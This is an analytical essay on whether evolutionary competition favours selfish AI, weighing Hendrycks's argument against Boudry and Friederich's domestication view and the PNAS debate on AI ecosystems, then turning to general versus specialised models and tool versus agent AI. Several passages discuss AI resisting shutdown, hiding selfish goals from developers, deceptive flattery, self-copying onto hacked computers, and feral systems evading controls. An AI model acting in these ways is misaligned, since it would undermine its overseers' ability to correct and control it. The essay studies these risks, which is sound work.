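Here *z* is the parent's value for the trait, *w* is the number of offspring it has, and Δ*z* is the average difference in the trait between the offspring and the parent. The first term, a covariance, measures whether parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second, an average, measures how far the offspring differ from their parents.

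Suppose half of all models resist being switched off (*z* = 1) and the rest do not (*z* = 0). Each resistant model leaves three copies, and each of the others leaves one. If the copies are exact, the covariance is 0.5 and the average *w* is 2, so the resistant share rises by 0.25, from 50% to 75%. But if developers remove the resistance from two-thirds of the copies that inherit it, the second term is −1, and the share falls from 50% to 25%. All three of Lewontin's conditions can therefore hold while a trait that helps models spread becomes rarer.

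The stricter version of the conditions in Hendrycks's appendix requires inheritance to be free of such bias. Laufer and colleagues' results suggest that it often isn't, at least for the traits they measured.

### The argument for selfish AI

Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it tends to spread its own information at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. His argument starts with companies that hand over work to AI because it is cheaper and faster. After months without a serious mistake, the companies reduce supervision to save money. Rivals have to do the same or lose business.

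Competition then favours agents with weaker rules. An agent with the instruction "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding agent can do, and can also commit profitable crimes. Competition also favours systems that are hard to remove. A system that a company depends on for its daily operations is more likely to survive than one it can easily switch off.

But extra options are useful only if the penalties are small or unlikely. If a fraud earns $1 million but has a one-in-ten chance of costing $20 million, the company loses $1 million on average and would do better with the stricter agent. So this part of the argument depends on how well courts, regulators and customers detect misconduct.

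Hendrycks also thinks competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself to play far better, but nobody can easily explain its moves. The comparison is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but poor evidence that competition favours selfishness, because AlphaZero was no harder to switch off than Deep Blue.

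A more basic difficulty is that Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly. He applies it to an AI that takes over a task and leaves people jobless, and to one so charming that people object to its removal. Competition probably favours such systems. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT but restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained. But this doesn't show that competition favours systems that seek power. Hendrycks notes that selfishness in this sense need not involve seeking power or even self-preservation, since an organism can sometimes spread its genes best by dying for its relatives.

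### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes selfish AI likely. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders decide which dogs reproduce. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from breeding, so many breeds are now gentle and obedient.

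Boudry and Friederich count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, current AI systems are domesticated. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by copying itself and competing with other models. AI development also differs from ordinary evolution because companies borrow ideas from one another's models, which mixes lineages, and because engineers can make large changes with some idea of what will happen.

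Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. In both cases the danger comes from the traits people choose to select for. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI would become dangerous in a different way if it "went feral", meaning that systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money.

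Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply, arguing that the distinction between artificial and natural selection has little practical importance because developers who want to stay in business must choose whatever is competitive. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also reward safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. Pan Am's security failures contributed to its bankruptcy after a bomb destroyed one of its flights over Lockerbie in 1988.

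Aviation shows that competition needn't make a technology more dangerous, but it is a favourable example because crashes are obvious and kill the airline's own customers. An AI system may harm people who never bought it, in ways that are hard to trace. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or nuclear reactors, because it has so many uses and engineers understand it less well.

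They also consider whether an AI might hide its selfish goals from the people selecting it. They answer that a system must have such goals before it can hide them, so hiding them doesn't explain how selection would create them. That is right, but training might create them in another way. Selection would then favour the systems that hid them best, even if people were doing the selecting.

### Breeders and ecosystems

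In *Evolvable AI* (*PNAS*, April 2026), the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and people lose control.

In Tierra, a simulation that the biologist Thomas Ray created around 1990, short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. The first program had 80 instructions, but parasites with only 45 soon evolved. They had lost their copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. These parasites were selfish but had no general intelligence and did not pursue multi-step goals. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of the *PNAS* paper, makes a similar point with the rabies virus,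 which manipulates much more intelligent animals. Selfish AI might therefore become dangerous long before AI matched human intelligence.

Müller and colleagues think some current methods are moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Their examples include the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite the agent's code, and tests the result on programming problems. The agents' success rate on one set of problems rose from 20% to 50%. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still breeding, because people chose the tests that determine which agents have descendants. He seems right about this system, even though it varies and selects agents automatically.

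The most important objection from Müller and colleagues is that breeding AI systems could gradually undermine the breeder's control. Farmers have bred animals for traits such as milk and wool, which don't affect the farmer's ability to control them. But developers select AI systems for cognitive capacity, which is what allows people to control other animals.

Boudry answers that programmers have spent decades selecting chess engines for better play without making them harder to control. But a chess engine knows nothing about people, computers or off switches, so its improvement couldn't have helped it escape. Sheepdogs would be a better example for Boudry, since breeders selected them for skill at understanding and responding to people, and they are among the easiest dogs to control. Still, sheepdogs are much less intelligent than shepherds, so we can't infer from them what would happen if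 that gap closed.

Müller and colleagues also point out that AI has many breeders. A company may select for obedience, but users of a freely available model can select for other traits, such as avoiding filters. Boudry replies that crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, whose different preferences produced different breeds. This is a fair answer to the idea that every lineage will become selfish. But copying a model is much easier than breeding a dog, so one careless breeder could do far more harm.

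If AI did escape control, attempts to remove it could make the problem worse. Antibiotics kill the most vulnerable bacteria first and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Imperfect controls on self-copying AI would likewise favour the systems that evaded them. Boudry accepts this but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won. He thinks people would need obedient AI systems to hunt down the feral ones.

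### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his criticisms into a letter that *PNAS* published in July 2026. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it was. They responded in the same journal, and Boudry continued the discussion on his own site.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeding can go wrong even when people stay in control, because developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in a million uses. A developer who tests it 100,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure. If people then use it a billion times, it will fail about 1,000 times.

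Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* answers that breeders have always worked this way. For thousands of years they chose dogs by appearance and behaviour without knowing anything about genes. That makes the situation familiar but doesn't reduce the risk, since a badly selected AI system could harm far more people than a badly bred dog.

Boudry also denies that language models truly deceive anyone. In biology, deception evolves because it helps the deceiver's genes spread, but he thinks a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it deceives people. This goes too far, because developers are more likely to keep and build on a model that pleases its users, so misleading flattery could help a model spread. But developers can also remove the flattery, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering.

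Müller and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and from others in which models broke into computers and made unauthorised copies of themselves there. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but the behaviour still removes one obstacle to an ecosystem scenario.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, give a useful way to judge what is still missing. They would check whether a system can:

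- create new copies of itself
- pass on lasting changes, for example to its instructions or memory
- produce variation, perhaps by rewriting its own code
- face pressures that favour some copies over others
- act on its surroundings, for instance by renting computers

Many of these abilities already exist separately, and the danger depends on whether they operate together without human approval.

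It is unclear how long selfishness would then take to evolve. Boudry has suggested thousands of generations in one essay and millions in another. If a generation took an hour, a thousand generations would take about six weeks, but a million would take 114 years. AI systems could also inherit improvements that their predecessors had designed or learned, which might reduce the number of generations needed.

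For now, people decide which models are developed further, so Boudry and Friederich's account fits most of the market better than Hendrycks's does. Competition therefore favours whatever people reward, including some traits they would reject if they noticed them. Competition would favour selfishness much more directly if systems began to reproduce without anyone's permission.

### General and specialised models in the market

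The dispute about selfishness does little to settle whether competition favours general systems. Hendrycks expects users to adapt AI to their own needs, and thinks groups of specialised agents may outperform uniform groups. In the market so far, general models have displaced some specialised models but not others.

In 2023, the financial company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a language model that got about half of its training text from finance. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues found that OpenAI's general model GPT-4 outperformed it on most of the financial tasks they tested. Harsha Nori and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, with carefully designed prompts but no extra medical training, also outperformed Google's specialised Med-PaLM 2 on nine sets of medical questions.

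These results suggest that a general model can quickly make a specialist obsolete. But BloombergGPT and Med-PaLM 2 were fairly general themselves, and GPT-4 may have been larger or better trained. Li and colleagues found that small models trained for a single task still did best on some tasks.

On Hugging Face, however, the most downloaded model when Laufer and colleagues collected their data was a small one that detects explicit images. They also found that descendants of multilingual models tended to support only English. Neither finding shows that specialists dominate the whole market. One company can download a model thousands of times automatically, and the data omit the strongest general models because their developers sell access without sharing the weights.

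Shared models are therefore often narrower versions of a broader parent model. This makes sense because fine-tuning a model for one job costs much less than training one from scratch. But the success of specialised models can then depend on someone continuing to build general ones.

As AI gets cheaper to run, it becomes harder for specialist systems to pay for themselves. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Suppose a general model does a task for 10 cents, and a specialist that cost $90,000 to build does it for 1 cent. The specialist pays for itself after a million tasks. If both running costs fall 13-fold, the saving per task shrinks from 9 cents to about 0.7 cents, and a new specialist needs 13 million tasks to pay for itself, unless it has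 also become cheaper to build.

Cheap general models can also displace expensive ones. When Anthropic released its strongest models in November 2026, it recommended Claude Opus 5.5, which ranks below them, for most coding and knowledge tasks. Buyers evidently don't always need the most capable model. Because Opus 5.5 is also a general model, the recommendation is evidence of how much capability buyers will pay for but doesn't show whether they prefer specialists.

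This resembles the conditions under which the benefits of a brain outweigh its drawbacks. An office whose work changes every week has more use for general ability than a company that checks millions of images for the same few features, much as a bumblebee has more use for it than a cactus bee, which visits one kind of flower.

The comparison fails in several ways, most of which favour general AI. A developer can train a model once and spread the cost across all its users, while each bumblebee has to grow its own brain. A $1 billion training run costs $1 per user if the model has a billion users. Customers can also stop paying when they have no work for the model, but an animal must feed its brain even at rest. Finally, a company isn't limited to one model as an animal is to one brain, so it can send easy tasks to a small model and hard ones to a large model. This last difference favours variety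 more than generality, because buyers can use specialised models for common tasks and still have a general model for the rest.

### Why buyers might prefer agents

Some researchers once hoped that AI would remain a tool. Holden Karnofsky, a prominent advocate of this idea, used Google Maps as an example in 2011 and 2012. It calculates and displays the best route, but the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would calculate the best action and then carry it out.

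Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will favour agents even if tools are safer. Most people want a task done rather than instructions for doing it. Waiting for a person to approve each action also takes up a larger share of the total time as AI gets faster. Suppose an AI takes ten minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes ten minutes to check it. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the total falls only from 20 minutes to 11, and the person's check takes up 91% of it.

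Human checking may also stop adding much. In "advanced chess", human players choose moves with the help of engines. At first these teams were stronger than an engine alone, but by about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern adds that an agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so the best agent can't be worse than the best tool. This assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. A buyer also has to consider the worst mistake a system could make, and it is easier to ignore a bad recommendation than to reverse a completed bank transfer. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain.

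His other argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose what to study, which experiments to run and how long to think. The history of language models supports this only partly, since they gained much of their general knowledge from a fixed collection of text they did not choose.

Sales of coding agents support the economic argument. Anthropic made its agent Claude Code generally available in May 2025 and reported that by November the agent's revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year. Some AI researchers were also spending large sums on such agents in 2026. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, notes that companies are trying to build agents because their users want them.

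Organisations adopted agents more slowly outside programming, at least at first. In a mid-2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 23% of respondents said their organisations were expanding the use of agents somewhere in the business, but no more than 10% said so for any particular function, such as marketing. Programming suits agents unusually well because tests can catch many mistakes and programmers can undo most of the others. Demand for agents may be weaker where errors are harder to notice or reverse.

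Even strong demand for agents would not be demand for systems with lasting goals of their own. Boudry cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who describes AI services made of many specialised models that start when needed, do a brief task and stop. Such a service could act for hours even if no single model ran for that long. It would also suit most buyers better than an agent that tried to keep itself running, because they would have to pay for that agent's computing time after the job was done.
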